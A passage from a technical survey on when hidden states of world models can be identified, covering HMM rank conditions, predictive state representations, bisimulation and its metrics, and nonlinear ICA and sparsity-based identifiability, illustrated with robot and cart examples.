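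| State coverage | Long-run share of time spent in the rarest state | The data contain few visits to some states |
| Mixing rate | Speed at which the hidden state's distribution forgets its starting point | The required trajectory becomes longer |

Some of these requirements can be relaxed. For instance, one action's transition matrix may be singular if the matrices of all the actions together are well conditioned. But some coverage of the states is necessary, because no estimator can learn about states the system never visits.

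The basic theorem requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. When there are fewer observations than states, Zhang and colleagues use blocks of several observations and require that some sequence of actions makes those blocks informative. They also require that no two states have the same observation probabilities, which excludes the drivetrain example.

Even when these conditions hold, identifying the model can still take an impractical amount of data. Zhang and colleagues construct a model with 2r states. Half of the states are biased coins, each with a different probability of heads between 1/4 and 1/2, and each of the others emits its own symbol. A second model changes the transitions out of the coin states so that the effects on the output cancel almost exactly unless there are at least r − 1 coin flips in a row. Such runs become exponentially rarer as r grows.

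By their formula, any method needs at least about 170 million observations to reliably tell the two models apart with 200 states, and about 10¹⁷ with 400 states. This is true even though the transition matrices are well conditioned and pairs of observations distinguish all mixtures of states. So much data is needed because past observations carry almost no information about certain differences between coin states. When Zhang and colleagues add a condition that excludes this, the required amount of data grows only polynomially with the number of states.

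### Checking whether a given model is identifiable

Rank conditions are usually only sufficient, so a model that fails them may still be unique. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) ask whether an algorithm could always determine correctly if a model is unique. The algorithm receives a fully specified hidden Markov model and a description of the permitted alternative models. It must decide whether any of these alternatives has the same output distribution as the given model but differs from it.

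Comparing two given models is easy. If models with n and n′ states have different output distributions, some sequence of length at most n + n′ − 1 has a different probability under each, so for the two-state coins it is enough to check sequences of up to three flips. The number of sequences grows exponentially with this length, but an algorithm can avoid checking each one by tracking a small set of vectors whose linear combinations represent them all. It is harder to search the infinite set of other models that might produce the same output distribution.

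Zubia and Jansen study three standards of uniqueness. The strictest requires every competing model to equal the target. The second allows the states to be permuted, and the third requires only bisimilarity, under which states that behave identically can be merged. The 0.2 and 0.8 coin fails all three because its states have different observation probabilities from those of the 0.4 and 0.6 coin.

All three decision problems are in PSPACE, which means that a computer can solve them with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may be exponential. If several entries of the model may share a parameter, the problems are at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. If every adjustable entry has its own parameter, they are still coNP-hard, which means at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying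 assignment. Both hardness results hold even with only two possible observations.

The reduction from polynomial equations adds a variable z. To test whether xy = 1/4 and x + y = 1 have a solution between 0 and 1, Zubia and Jansen rewrite the equations so that z = 0 forces x = y = 0, while z = 1 restores the original equations. They then build a family of models whose output probabilities encode the rewritten equations. The target is the model with z = 0, and a different model with the same output probabilities exists exactly when the original equations have a solution. In this example, that model has x = y = 1/2 and z = 1. An algorithm that could always detect whether such a model exists could therefore also determine whether any system of such equations has a solution.

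So there is probably no fast test that works for every model. This is a worst-case result, so particular models may still be easy to check. The rank conditions in the three-view argument are still useful, because any model that meets them is identifiable.

Engineers can apply such a check to the learned model without knowing the true one. Suppose that the learned model matches the true output probabilities exactly, that the permitted family contains the true model, and that the check finds no other model in the family with the same output probabilities except relabellings. The true model must then be a relabelling of the learned one. With finite data the match is only approximate, so an error bound like that of Zhang and colleagues has to replace the assumption of an exact match.

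### Predictive state representations

Another option is to give up on recovering hidden states and keep only what predictions determine. A predictive state representation describes a system's current state by the probabilities of future tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if someone takes those actions. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that if we know the probability of every possible test, we know everything there is to know about the system's state.

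To build the representation, we make a table with a row for each test and a column for each history, where each entry is the probability of that test after that history. The table is infinite, but for a system with n hidden states its rank is at most n. We can therefore choose a finite set of core tests whose probabilities determine all the others by fixed linear formulas. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop* calls finding these tests the discovery problem. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that k core tests are enough exactly when the rank of the table is at most k.

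All three fair coins produce the same table. Its columns are identical because past flips do not affect future ones, so its rank is one and the disagreement about hidden states disappears. The drivetrain's table has rank three. Its core tests could be "the next reading is an alarm", "the next reading is normal and the one after is an alarm", and a test that always succeeds. After a first alarm, the probabilities of these tests are 0.3, 0.3 and 1 in both drivetrain models.

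*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) writes the predictive state of a system described by a POMDP as a linear function of the belief, the list of hidden-state probabilities given the history. The beliefs in the two drivetrain models differ, but the models' linear functions map them to the same predictions.

Predictive representations are also more general than POMDPs with finitely many states. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop* notes that some systems have a table of finite rank although no such POMDP can reproduce them. These systems have no true finite set of hidden states to find.

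The disadvantage is that the representation has no variable for "degraded". Engineers can use the representation to bound the chance of an alarm within ten steps, but they can't use it to state a limit on the drivetrain's condition unless predictions determine that condition.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, work back from a predictive model to a POMDP. The predictive model gives the transition matrices only up to a similarity transformation. Shaw and colleagues take the actions with full-rank transition matrices, compute their observation matrices in the transformed coordinates, and find the eigenvectors of a random weighted sum of these observation matrices. If several states have the same observation probabilities under all these actions, their eigenvalues coincide and the eigenvectors are not unique.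 For the drivetrain, the method could separate the critical condition from the other two but could not tell healthy from degraded.

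## Bisimulation: recovering states only up to identical behaviour

The warehouse robot's healthy and degraded drivetrains give the same reading, but a degraded one is more likely to become critical, so a model that merges the two conditions loses information about future alarms. If both were equally likely to become critical, no reading at any time could distinguish them, and merging them would lose nothing. Bisimulation defines exactly when states can be merged without losing such information.

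### The definition

Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1991. Take a Markov chain in which each state s has a label L(s), which records the facts about s that we want to keep track of. A bisimulation divides the states into groups so that any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

L(s) = L(t) and P(C | s) = P(C | t) for every group C,

where P(C | s) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group.

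In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig extended the idea to decision processes. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give their conditions, which must hold for every action a and every group C:

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a).

If the states have labels, those must match too. Putting every state in a group of its own always satisfies the definition, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which merges all bisimilar states.

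### Four states reduced to two

A cart stands at the left or right end of a track, beside a lamp that is on or off. The label is the cart's position, and the reward is 1 at the right end and 0 at the left. The action "wait" leaves the cart where it is. "Move" takes it to the other end with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. Whatever the cart does, the lamp switches over with probability 0.3 at each step. The probabilities for "move" are:

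| Present state | Next: left, on | Next: left, off | Next: right, on | Next: right, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, on | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Left, off | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Right, on | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Right, off | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with one large block and splitting it only when necessary.

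1. Put all four states in one block.
2. Split the block by label and reward. This gives a left block and a right block, each with two states.
3. For each action, compare the probabilities with which the states in a block enter each block. From the left, "move" enters the right block with probability 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.9 if it is off. The other comparisons also agree, so nothing splits and the procedure stops.

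The result is a two-state model with no lamp.

One split can force another. Suppose the lamp drains power from the motor, so that with the lamp on, moves from the left succeed only 80% of the time. Step 3 now splits the left block, because 0.8 differs from 0.9. On the next pass the right block splits too, which leaves all four states separate. A cart at the right end enters the state "left, on" with probability 0.63 if the lamp is on now and 0.27 if it is off. The lamp has no direct effect on a cart at the right end, but it changes what is likely to happen after the cart's next move.

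According to Ferns and colleagues, the number of operations grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that works on a description in terms of variables, such as position and lamp, without listing every state.

The two-state model is often all we need. Castro, Panangaden and Precup prove in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that bisimilar states give the same probability to every sequence of rewards under any fixed sequence of actions. The proof uses induction on the length of the sequence, and the same argument works for labels. From two bisimilar states, the first step enters each group with the same probability, and by the induction hypothesis all members of a group give the same probabilities to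 the rest of the sequence. So any question about the labels, such as how likely the cart is to reach the right end within ten steps, has the same answer in both models.

Bisimulation is also a realistic target. If the data contain only labels and rewards, the lamp does not affect them, so no method could recover it.

### What the labels leave out

Now suppose the lamp comes on when a person steps onto the track, while the label and reward still depend only on the cart's position. None of the probabilities have changed, so the coarsest bisimulation still deletes the lamp. The two-state model predicts every reward correctly, but engineers cannot use it to state the rule "never move while the lamp is on".

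Including the lamp in the label fixes this. Refinement then starts from four blocks and merges no states. This is easy to compute, since Dean and Givan's algorithm accepts any starting partition. The hard part is thinking of the hazard beforehand and finding a way to label it.

Removing the reward does not solve the problem. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term from a bisimulation-based training method and groups states that evolve similarly under the same actions. But with neither rewards nor labels, the exact definition of bisimulation allows all states to merge into one group. Something else in the training has to keep them apart, and nothing guarantees that it will preserve information about the lamp.

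### Neighbouring notions

Several other definitions also count some differences between states or models as irrelevant. In the table, r^π and P^π are the rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the actions of a policy π.

| Notion | Exact condition | Compared with bisimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation equivalence | Renaming the states turns one model into the other | Stronger: it does not allow merging |
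| Output equivalence | Both states give every sequence of labels and rewards the same probability, under every action sequence | Weaker |
| Policy-specific bisimulation | Labels match, r^π(s) = r^π(t), and P^π(C given s) = P^π(C given t) for every group C | Neither stronger nor weaker |
| Value equivalence | Both models give the same expected r + γv(z′) from each state, for every policy and every function v in chosen sets | Weaker: it compares only expected values |
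| Separation of irrelevant factors | z = (c, e), where c and e evolve independently, actions affect only c, and the reward depends only on c | Dropping e is a bisimulation if the labels ignore e, but may not be the coarsest |

Two models are bisimilar if they differ only in the names of their states once the bisimilar states within each model have been merged. The two-state and four-state cart models are therefore bisimilar but not permutation equivalent.

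Castro and colleagues show why output equivalence is weaker than bisimilarity. Two processes each give a reward of 0, then 1, and then either 1 forever or 2 forever, with equal probability. In one process, the first step leads at random to one of two states, each of which fixes the later rewards. In the other, the first step leads to a single state, and the later rewards are determined at random one step later. The reward sequences have the same probabilities, but the starting states are not bisimilar because their successors differ. Similarly, a machine that already has a hidden crack and one that may crack later could produce the same readings, but an inspection today would find a crack only in the first. The two-state fair coins are also output equivalent but not bisimilar.

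Policy-specific bisimulation depends on which actions the policy takes. If the lamp drains the motor but the policy always waits, the lamp-on and lamp-off states behave identically and merge, even though they would behave differently if the agent moved. Conversely, in the original example, a policy that moves only when the lamp is on separates states that ordinary bisimulation merges. Models trained on data from a single behaviour policy can wrongly merge states that differ only under actions the policy never takes.

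Value equivalence can hide a danger because it compares only expected values. Suppose one model sends the cart to a state worth 5, and another sends it to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected value is 5 in both models, but if the state worth 0 is a collision, the second model predicts a 50% chance of a collision at that step and the first predicts none.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) uses the separation in the last row to describe camera images with distracting backgrounds. It describes c as controllable and e as uncontrollable noise, but whether an agent can control something is a poor guide to whether it matters. In the Reacher task, the arm has to touch a target that it can't move, yet the reward depends on the target's position. A lamp that the agent can switch on and off, but that affects nothing else,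 is controllable but irrelevant.

### Distances between nearly identical states

Exact bisimulation is fragile. If estimation error changes one of the cart's probabilities from 0.9 to 0.899, states that should merge no longer do. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, defined for rewards between 0 and 1:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

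The constants c_R and c_T are positive weights that sum to at most 1. W_d is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total of m × d(i, j) over all ways of turning one distribution of next states into the other, where m is the probability moved from state i to state j. Since d appears on both sides, we compute it by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. In the limit, the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves this result for infinite state spaces, which are needed to represent continuous joint angles.

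For example, suppose state v gives a reward of 1 forever and state u gives a reward of 0 forever. State s gives a reward of 0 and leads to v with probability 0.2 and to u otherwise. State t is the same except that it leads to v with probability 0.3. There is only one action, and the weights are c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9.

- For u and v, the formula gives d(u, v) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 1.
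- Turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving probability 0.1 from u to v, at a cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- So d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

If the discount factor γ is at most c_T, the difference between the best achievable values of two states is at most d/c_R. Here the bound is 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1.8 for s and 2.7 for t, so their difference equals the bound.

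The bound can be much looser for merged states. If we cluster states within a distance ε of a chosen state, the values can be wrong by up to 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). With the same constants and ε = 0.01, the maximum error is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Finding the best approximate grouping is also hard. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, show that deciding whether two decision processes are exactly equivalent takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest process equivalent to a given one within a tolerance ε is NP-hard.

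For safety, the discounting is a more serious weakness. If two states differ only in rewards more than 100 steps away, their distance is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Two states can therefore be very close even if one is much more likely to lead to an accident eventually.

### How far a world model can shrink

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. They ask how much we can simplify such a world without any agent, however capable, noticing the change. Their world model has internal states, takes in the agent's actions and returns outcomes. A reduction is a map that merges internal states while preserving the outcome probabilities. The merged model's next state must also depend only on its present state, the action and the outcome. They prove that a map is a reduction exactly when the groups of states it merges form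 a bisimulation.

One example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The deck has 13! possible orders, about 6.2 billion. Orders with the same pattern of colours are bisimilar, so if seven cards are red and six are black, the orders fall into only 1,716 groups.

The published definition of bisimulation needs a correction because it compares the probabilities of outcomes and of next groups separately, which misses correlations between them. Suppose two states each return 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first moves to state X after a 0 and to state Y after a 1, and the second does the opposite. The separate probabilities agree, but if X always returns 0 and Y always returns 1, the first state produces 00 or 11 and the second produces 01 or 10. Rosas and colleagues' proof uses the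 correct condition, which compares the next groups given both the action and the outcome. Castro and colleagues had found the same gap between two definitions of bisimulation for beliefs about a hidden state.

Merging bisimilar states does not always give the smallest model. Let state X return 0 forever, let Y return 1 forever, and let Z produce either sequence with equal probability. Z is not bisimilar to X or Y, but the probability it gives to any sequence is the average of theirs, so we can delete Z and enter X or Y with equal probability instead. Rosas and colleagues call the number of states with linearly independent sequence probabilities the canonical dimension. If this dimension is lower than the number of states, a linear transformation always gives a smaller model with the same outcomes.

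In general, however, the smaller model can contain negative "probabilities". It still predicts outcomes correctly, but we can't simulate a path through its states or interpret them as conditions of the world. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities. They state that a model is minimal if its states are linearly independent, but this is true only if a smaller model must match it from every starting state. For example, the states of the 0.2 and 0.8 coin are linearly independent, but when that coin starts in its usual random way, a one-state coin produces flips with the same probabilities.

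The situation is simpler for predictive models, whose states contain only information from past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging bisimilar states in any predictive model of a given process gives the same smallest predictive model, up to renaming of states. Each of its states is a group of histories that give identical predictions for every future sequence of actions. Output statistics therefore determine this model completely, but its states, like those of any predictive state representation, may not correspond to physical conditions.

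### Learning the groups from images

Partition refinement needs the transition probabilities, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to find the groups directly. Their method, VIBES, turns the history of images and actions into a short random code. Many world models learn by reconstructing every pixel, including irrelevant backgrounds. VIBES instead requires that, given the code and the action, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the reward or the next code. During training, a second network is trained to predict the next code from the full history, and the encoder is penalized for any advantage this network has over the main model.

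If both requirements hold exactly, grouping histories with the same code distribution should give a bisimulation. The proof shows that any two histories in the same group have the same distribution over next codes. But bisimulation requires them to have the same probability of entering each next group, which equal distributions over next codes don't guarantee when codes are random.

Suppose the code is a single bit, and three groups of histories produce a 1 with probability 0, ½ and 1. One history always leads to the middle group, and another leads to the two outer groups with equal probability. The next bit is a fair coin flip in both cases, even though the next groups differ. Freed and colleagues therefore require the encoder to be identifiable, meaning that the distribution of codes determines the probabilities of the groups that produced them. A deterministic encoder trivially meets this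 condition. So does an encoder that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a group's central value, because two different distributions of central values remain different after known Gaussian noise is added.

VIBES uses Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and this creates another problem. Every code value is possible, if extremely unlikely, after every history. Exact sufficiency would then require all histories to have the same reward distribution, so no useful encoder can achieve it. For the encoder they actually use, Freed and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the training objective equals

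C − Δ − M.

C is a constant, Δ is the information about the next code and the reward that the history adds to the present code, and M is the prediction model's own error. Training therefore pushes Δ down, but nobody can measure Δ directly, and Freed and colleagues do not derive a bound on the loss of value from it. The objective also does not favour coarse groups, since an encoder that keeps the entire history is also sufficient. Only the limited capacity of the noisy code pushes the encoder to discard information.

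In practice, VIBES discards much of the distracting detail. On six simulated control tasks with distracting videos, colours and camera movements, it scored an average of 701, compared with 599 for Sun and colleagues' method and 277 for DreamerV3, a leading method based on reconstruction. The theory may explain only part of this result, because VIBES still scored 606 without the second network. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, 8% of a frame's nearest neighbours in VIBES's code space shared its background, compared with 41% for DreamerV3 and about 1% expected by chance.

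In the Reacher arm task, one of the six, the encoder seems to have merged states that differed in more than their background. Nearest neighbours in its representation included poses in which the arm and the target had rotated together around the shoulder. Such a rotation changes neither the reward nor the best actions, so the merging is correct for this task. But it removes the absolute shoulder angle, so the representation can't be used to limit that joint or to keep the arm away from a person on one side of the table. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information irrelevant to one reward may be essential to another, so a new reward requires a new representation.

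## Identification from side information and change over time

Recovering latents that do not affect the reward, such as the absolute shoulder angle in the Reacher task, requires information beyond the reward. Nonlinear ICA cannot recover the sources from their independence alone, but it can if a variable u is also observed, such as a time segment, a label or the previous observation. The sources must be independent given u, and their distributions must change enough as u changes.

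### Comparing the same picture across conditions

Suppose the arm does two jobs, and u records which one. In job 0, both joint angles are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1. In job 1, the shoulder's variance rises to 4 and the elbow's stays at 1. The joints move independently within each job. For a picture x of the arm in pose (z₁, z₂),

log p(x | job 1) − log p(x | job 0) = (3/8) z₁² − log 2.

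The observation map moves some poses closer together and others further apart, which changes the density of the pictures, but this change is the same in both jobs and so cancels. The left-hand side depends only on the pictures and their job labels. With unlimited data, we can therefore determine how far the shoulder is from zero without knowing g.

A classifier trained to predict the job from the picture estimates this log ratio, up to a constant. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used this idea in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each observation came from. If the segments differ enough, the network's last hidden layer contains linear mixtures of functions of the individual sources, and linear ICA then separates them. In the simplest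 models, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note, these functions are squares, so the method cannot distinguish ten degrees to the left from ten degrees to the right.

Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka published in 2017, handles sources whose distributions never change but whose present values depend on their own past. The network learns to tell pairs of consecutive observations from pairs taken at random times. The sources are independent of one another at every time lag, so the shoulder angle now is independent of the elbow angle a second ago. These extra constraints exclude the false solutions. The theorem requires the sources to depend strongly enough on their past and to be sufficiently non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that a 2014 paper by Sprekeler and others probably gave the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear maps. That proof required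 every source to have a different pattern of correlation with its own past, which is often unrealistic.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner unified the two methods in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). They allow u to be any observed variable for which

log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u).

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains that the classifier learns to tell a true pair (x, u) from one in which u comes from a different, randomly chosen example.

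### The theorem for identifiable variational autoencoders

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replaced the classifier with a full probability model, the identifiable variational autoencoder or iVAE. Observations follow x = g(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z. Given u, the n latents are independent, and each has a density from an exponential family:

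p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u) × exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) λᵢₖ(u)).

The functions Tᵢⱼ are the sufficient statistics. They and Qᵢ are the same for every u. The weights λᵢⱼ(u) change with u, and so does Zᵢ(u), which makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The noise has a known distribution, whose Fourier transform is non-zero almost everywhere.
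- The map g is invertible.
- The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and the k statistics of each latent are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
- There are nk + 1 values u₀, …, uₙₖ for which the square matrix L, with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀), is invertible.

The last one is the sufficient-variability condition. Now take any rival model in the family with the same p(x | u) for every u, and write z̃ for its latents and T̃ for its statistics. The theorem states that

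T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. The proof has three steps.

1. Equate the two likelihoods p(x | u). Adding independent noise multiplies Fourier transforms, so we can divide both sides by the transform of the noise. The noise-free densities must then be equal too.
2. Take logarithms, and subtract the equation for u₀ from the equation for each other value of u. The terms for Qᵢ and for the stretching by the observation map do not depend on u, so they disappear. What remains is Lᵀ T(z) = L̃ᵀ T̃(z̃) + b, where L̃ is the rival's matrix of weight differences and b is constant.
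3. Multiply by the inverse of Lᵀ. This gives the result with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ, and a short argument with derivatives shows that A is invertible.

The subtraction works only if the same observation map applies for every u. If someone moves the camera between jobs, the stretching terms no longer cancel.

The matrix A can still mix the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that recovery is componentwise if k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, or if k = 1 and no statistic is monotonic (always increasing or always decreasing). Neither condition holds for Gaussian latents with fixed, equal variances when only the means change. The statistic is then z itself, which is monotonic, and a rival model can rotate the latents and all their means together without changing the data. So if the arm's jobs differ only in their average pose, we can get at most linear identifiability.

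### Two joints and three jobs

For a zero-mean Gaussian with variance σ², the statistic is z² and its weight is λ = −1/(2σ²). With n = 2 and k = 1, the theorem requires three values of u.

| Variances (shoulder, elbow) in the three jobs | λ(u₁) − λ(u₀) | λ(u₂) − λ(u₀) | Determinant of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 9) | (3/8, 0) | (0, 4/9) | 1/6 |
| (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) | (3/8, 3/8) | (4/9, 4/9) | 0 |

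In the first row L is invertible, so for a rival that also uses zero-mean Gaussians,

z₁² = A₁₁ z̃₁² + A₁₂ z̃₂² + c₁.

The left-hand side reaches its minimum along a whole line, the poses with z₁ = 0. If both coefficients were positive, the right-hand side would reach its minimum at only one point, and if either were negative it would have no minimum. So one coefficient must be zero, and z₁ equals one of the rival's coordinates up to sign and scale. The same holds for z₂.

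In the second row, the cloud of poses is round in every job and only its size changes. Every rotation leaves all three distributions unchanged, and so does the spiral map, which turns each ring around the origin by a different angle. Because the spiral map is nonlinear, even linear identifiability fails. Adding more jobs of this kind would not restore it.

The condition holds exactly when the three points (λ₁, λ₂) do not lie on one line. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that randomly and independently chosen weights satisfy it with probability one. But points that almost lie on a line still cause problems in practice. With variances (1, 1), (4, 4.1) and (9, 9), L is invertible, but its inverse can magnify errors in the estimated densities several hundredfold.

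The number of conditions needed also grows with the number of latents. Ten latents whose means and variances both change require 21 values of u, and the latents must be independent for each value of u. An arm reaching for objects on a shelf would probably violate this requirement, because the shoulder and elbow have to move together.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on five simulated sources in 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. The average correlation between true and learned sources was above 0.95, while three autoencoders that did not use the segment labels failed to recover the sources. Time-contrastive learning failed when one observed variable alone was enough to identify the segment, because its classifier could then succeed without separating the sources. The iVAE avoided this problem because it has to model all the observed variables.

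When observations are noisy, a picture does not determine the pose, so the theorem recovers only the probabilities of different poses given the picture, with the same ambiguity as before. The noise must also be independent of the pose, which rules out motion blur. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that later work can identify an unknown noise distribution under fairly general conditions. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended their theorem to discrete observations but withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof.

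### Recovering the transition function

In the models so far, each source has its own history. But the parts of a machine's state influence one another over time, and a planner needs to know how. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, therefore consider

zₜ = m(zₜ₋₁, sₜ) and xₜ = g(zₜ),

where m is an unknown nonlinear transition function and sₜ is process noise, such as gusts of wind. The variable u is usually a regime label, for example one for each set of wind conditions. They make four assumptions about a system with K latents:

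- The map g is invertible, and the pairs (sₜ, zₜ₋₁) and (zₜ, zₜ₋₁) determine each other. The previous state has to appear in both pairs because m alone turns 2K numbers into K, which no smooth map can do without losing information.
- Each noise variable affects only one latent, and the noise variables are independent given u.
- The distribution of the next state varies enough with u. There must be 2K values of u for which certain vectors of derivatives of the log densities are linearly independent.
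- The distribution of the noise varies enough in the same sense.

Weiran Yao and others had essentially proved in 2021 that the first three assumptions are enough to recover the states componentwise. Hızlı and colleagues prove that adding the fourth also allows componentwise recovery of the noise. The previous state, the noise and the next state are then known up to a relabelling and rescaling of each axis, so the transition function is known in those coordinates.

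If the regimes are labelled, the functions are continuous, and the noise doesn't depend on the previous state, a simpler argument gives the same result without the fourth assumption. For a fixed previous state, increasing one noise variable always moves its latent in the same direction. The percentile rank of the noise therefore equals the rank of the new latent among all transitions from that state, or the reverse. Once we know the states, we can compute these ranks and so recover the noise up to a change of scale.

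Hızlı and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder based on this theory. On synthetic data with 20 regimes, built to satisfy the assumptions, the average correlation with the true states was 0.94, against 0.89 for the best competing method. For the noise, the correlation was 0.64, against 0.42 for the best competitor. The theorem guarantees full recovery of the noise with unlimited data and perfect training, so the trained model fell well short of that. Even so, its squared error for predictions eight steps ahead was 0.20, compared with 0.59 for a model with linear transitions.

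They also used videos of a cartpole, a cart with a pole hinged to it, whose state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The strength of gravity differed between regimes. The correlation with the true states was 0.95 on the input frames and 0.91 over the next eight steps, while the best competing scores were 0.85 and 0.78. These scores are evidence that the method works in practice, but they do little to test the theorem, which does not cover this experiment. The theorem requires eight values of u for four latents, and there were only five training regimes. The state also includes speeds, so g is not invertible unless each observation contains several frames.

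The cartpole model did not automatically generalize to new conditions either. Hızlı and colleagues trained it with gravity settings from 5 to 40, and the correlation dropped sharply when they tested it at 90. Fine-tuning on 50 new sequences brought the correlation back to the level of a model trained on data from all the settings.

On motion-capture recordings of one person walking, the method's prediction error was slightly lower than the best competitor's (3.82 against 4.03), even though the recordings contain only one regime and so violate the variability assumptions. Good predictions therefore don't show that the conditions for recovering the state hold.

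### Sparse mechanisms

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) introduces another source of identifying information: each latent depends on only a few past latents or actions. In the paper's example, a camera films a tree, a ball and a robot that someone drives by remote control. The robot can push the ball, and both can bump into the tree, but nothing moves the tree. A graph represents these dependencies, with arrows from past latents and actions to the latents they influence. The learner has to find the model that fits the data with the fewest arrows.

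Lachapelle and colleagues show in an extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), that independence given the past is not enough without such a restriction. In a small case of their counterexample, each of two latents becomes 0.5 times its own last value plus 0.3 times the other's, plus Gaussian noise of equal variance, and an action pushes only the first latent. The rotated coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 also fit the data exactly. They evolve separately, with factors of 0.8 and 0.2, and their noise is still independent.

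In this example, choosing the model with the fewest arrows gives the wrong answer. The true model has five arrows, four between latents and one from the action, while the rotated model has four, two of each kind. The theorem for arrows between latents excludes such cases by requiring sufficient influence, which means that as the state changes, the strengths of the influences must vary in as many independent ways as there are arrows. A linear system with Gaussian noise of fixed variance fails this condition because these strengths never change.

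The second derivatives of the log transition density show why sparsity helps when the condition holds. They form a table M with a row for each latent and a column for each action, and an entry is zero if there is no arrow from that action to that latent. The learned model's table is JᵀM, where J contains the derivatives of the true latents with respect to the learned ones. If J mixes latents, it generally fills in some of M's zeros, which adds arrows. Sufficient influence ensures that the added terms do not cancel everywhere. The learned graph must then contain every true arrow, up to relabelling. If it has no extra arrows, J cannot contain any mixing that would have created one.

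The graph determines which latents can remain mixed. After relabelling, a true latent i can depend on the learned coordinate for latent j only if every action or past latent that influences i also influences j, and j influences every latent that i influences. In the original scene, these rules separate all three objects. If the robot is programmed to follow the ball, the robot and the ball influence each other, and the arrows between latents no longer separate them. The robot's position can still be recovered because of the arrow from the remote control, but the learned coordinate for the ball may depend on both positions.

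Recovery is componentwise if the graph satisfies the following criterion for every latent i:

The condition on latent variable i is that no other latent variable is a parent of all of i's children, a child of all of i's parents, and a target of every action that affects i: (⋂ Pa(c) over children c of i) ∩ (⋂ Ch(p) over parents p of i) ∩ (⋂ Ch(a) over actions a on i) = {i}.

Pa and Ch are the sets of latents that are parents and children in the graph. The criterion is that no other latent shares all of i's parents, all of its children and all of the actions that affect it. This holds whenever every latent depends on its own past and no two latents influence each other. It can also hold through actions alone, even if each action affects several latents. With three latents, for example, three actions are enough if one affects latents 1 and 2, another affects 1 and 3, and the third affects 2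 and 3.

A two-joint arm is a less favourable case. Torque at the elbow also pushes back on the upper arm, so each motor accelerates both joints. Every motor then has an arrow to every joint, so sparse actions cannot separate the shoulder from the elbow.

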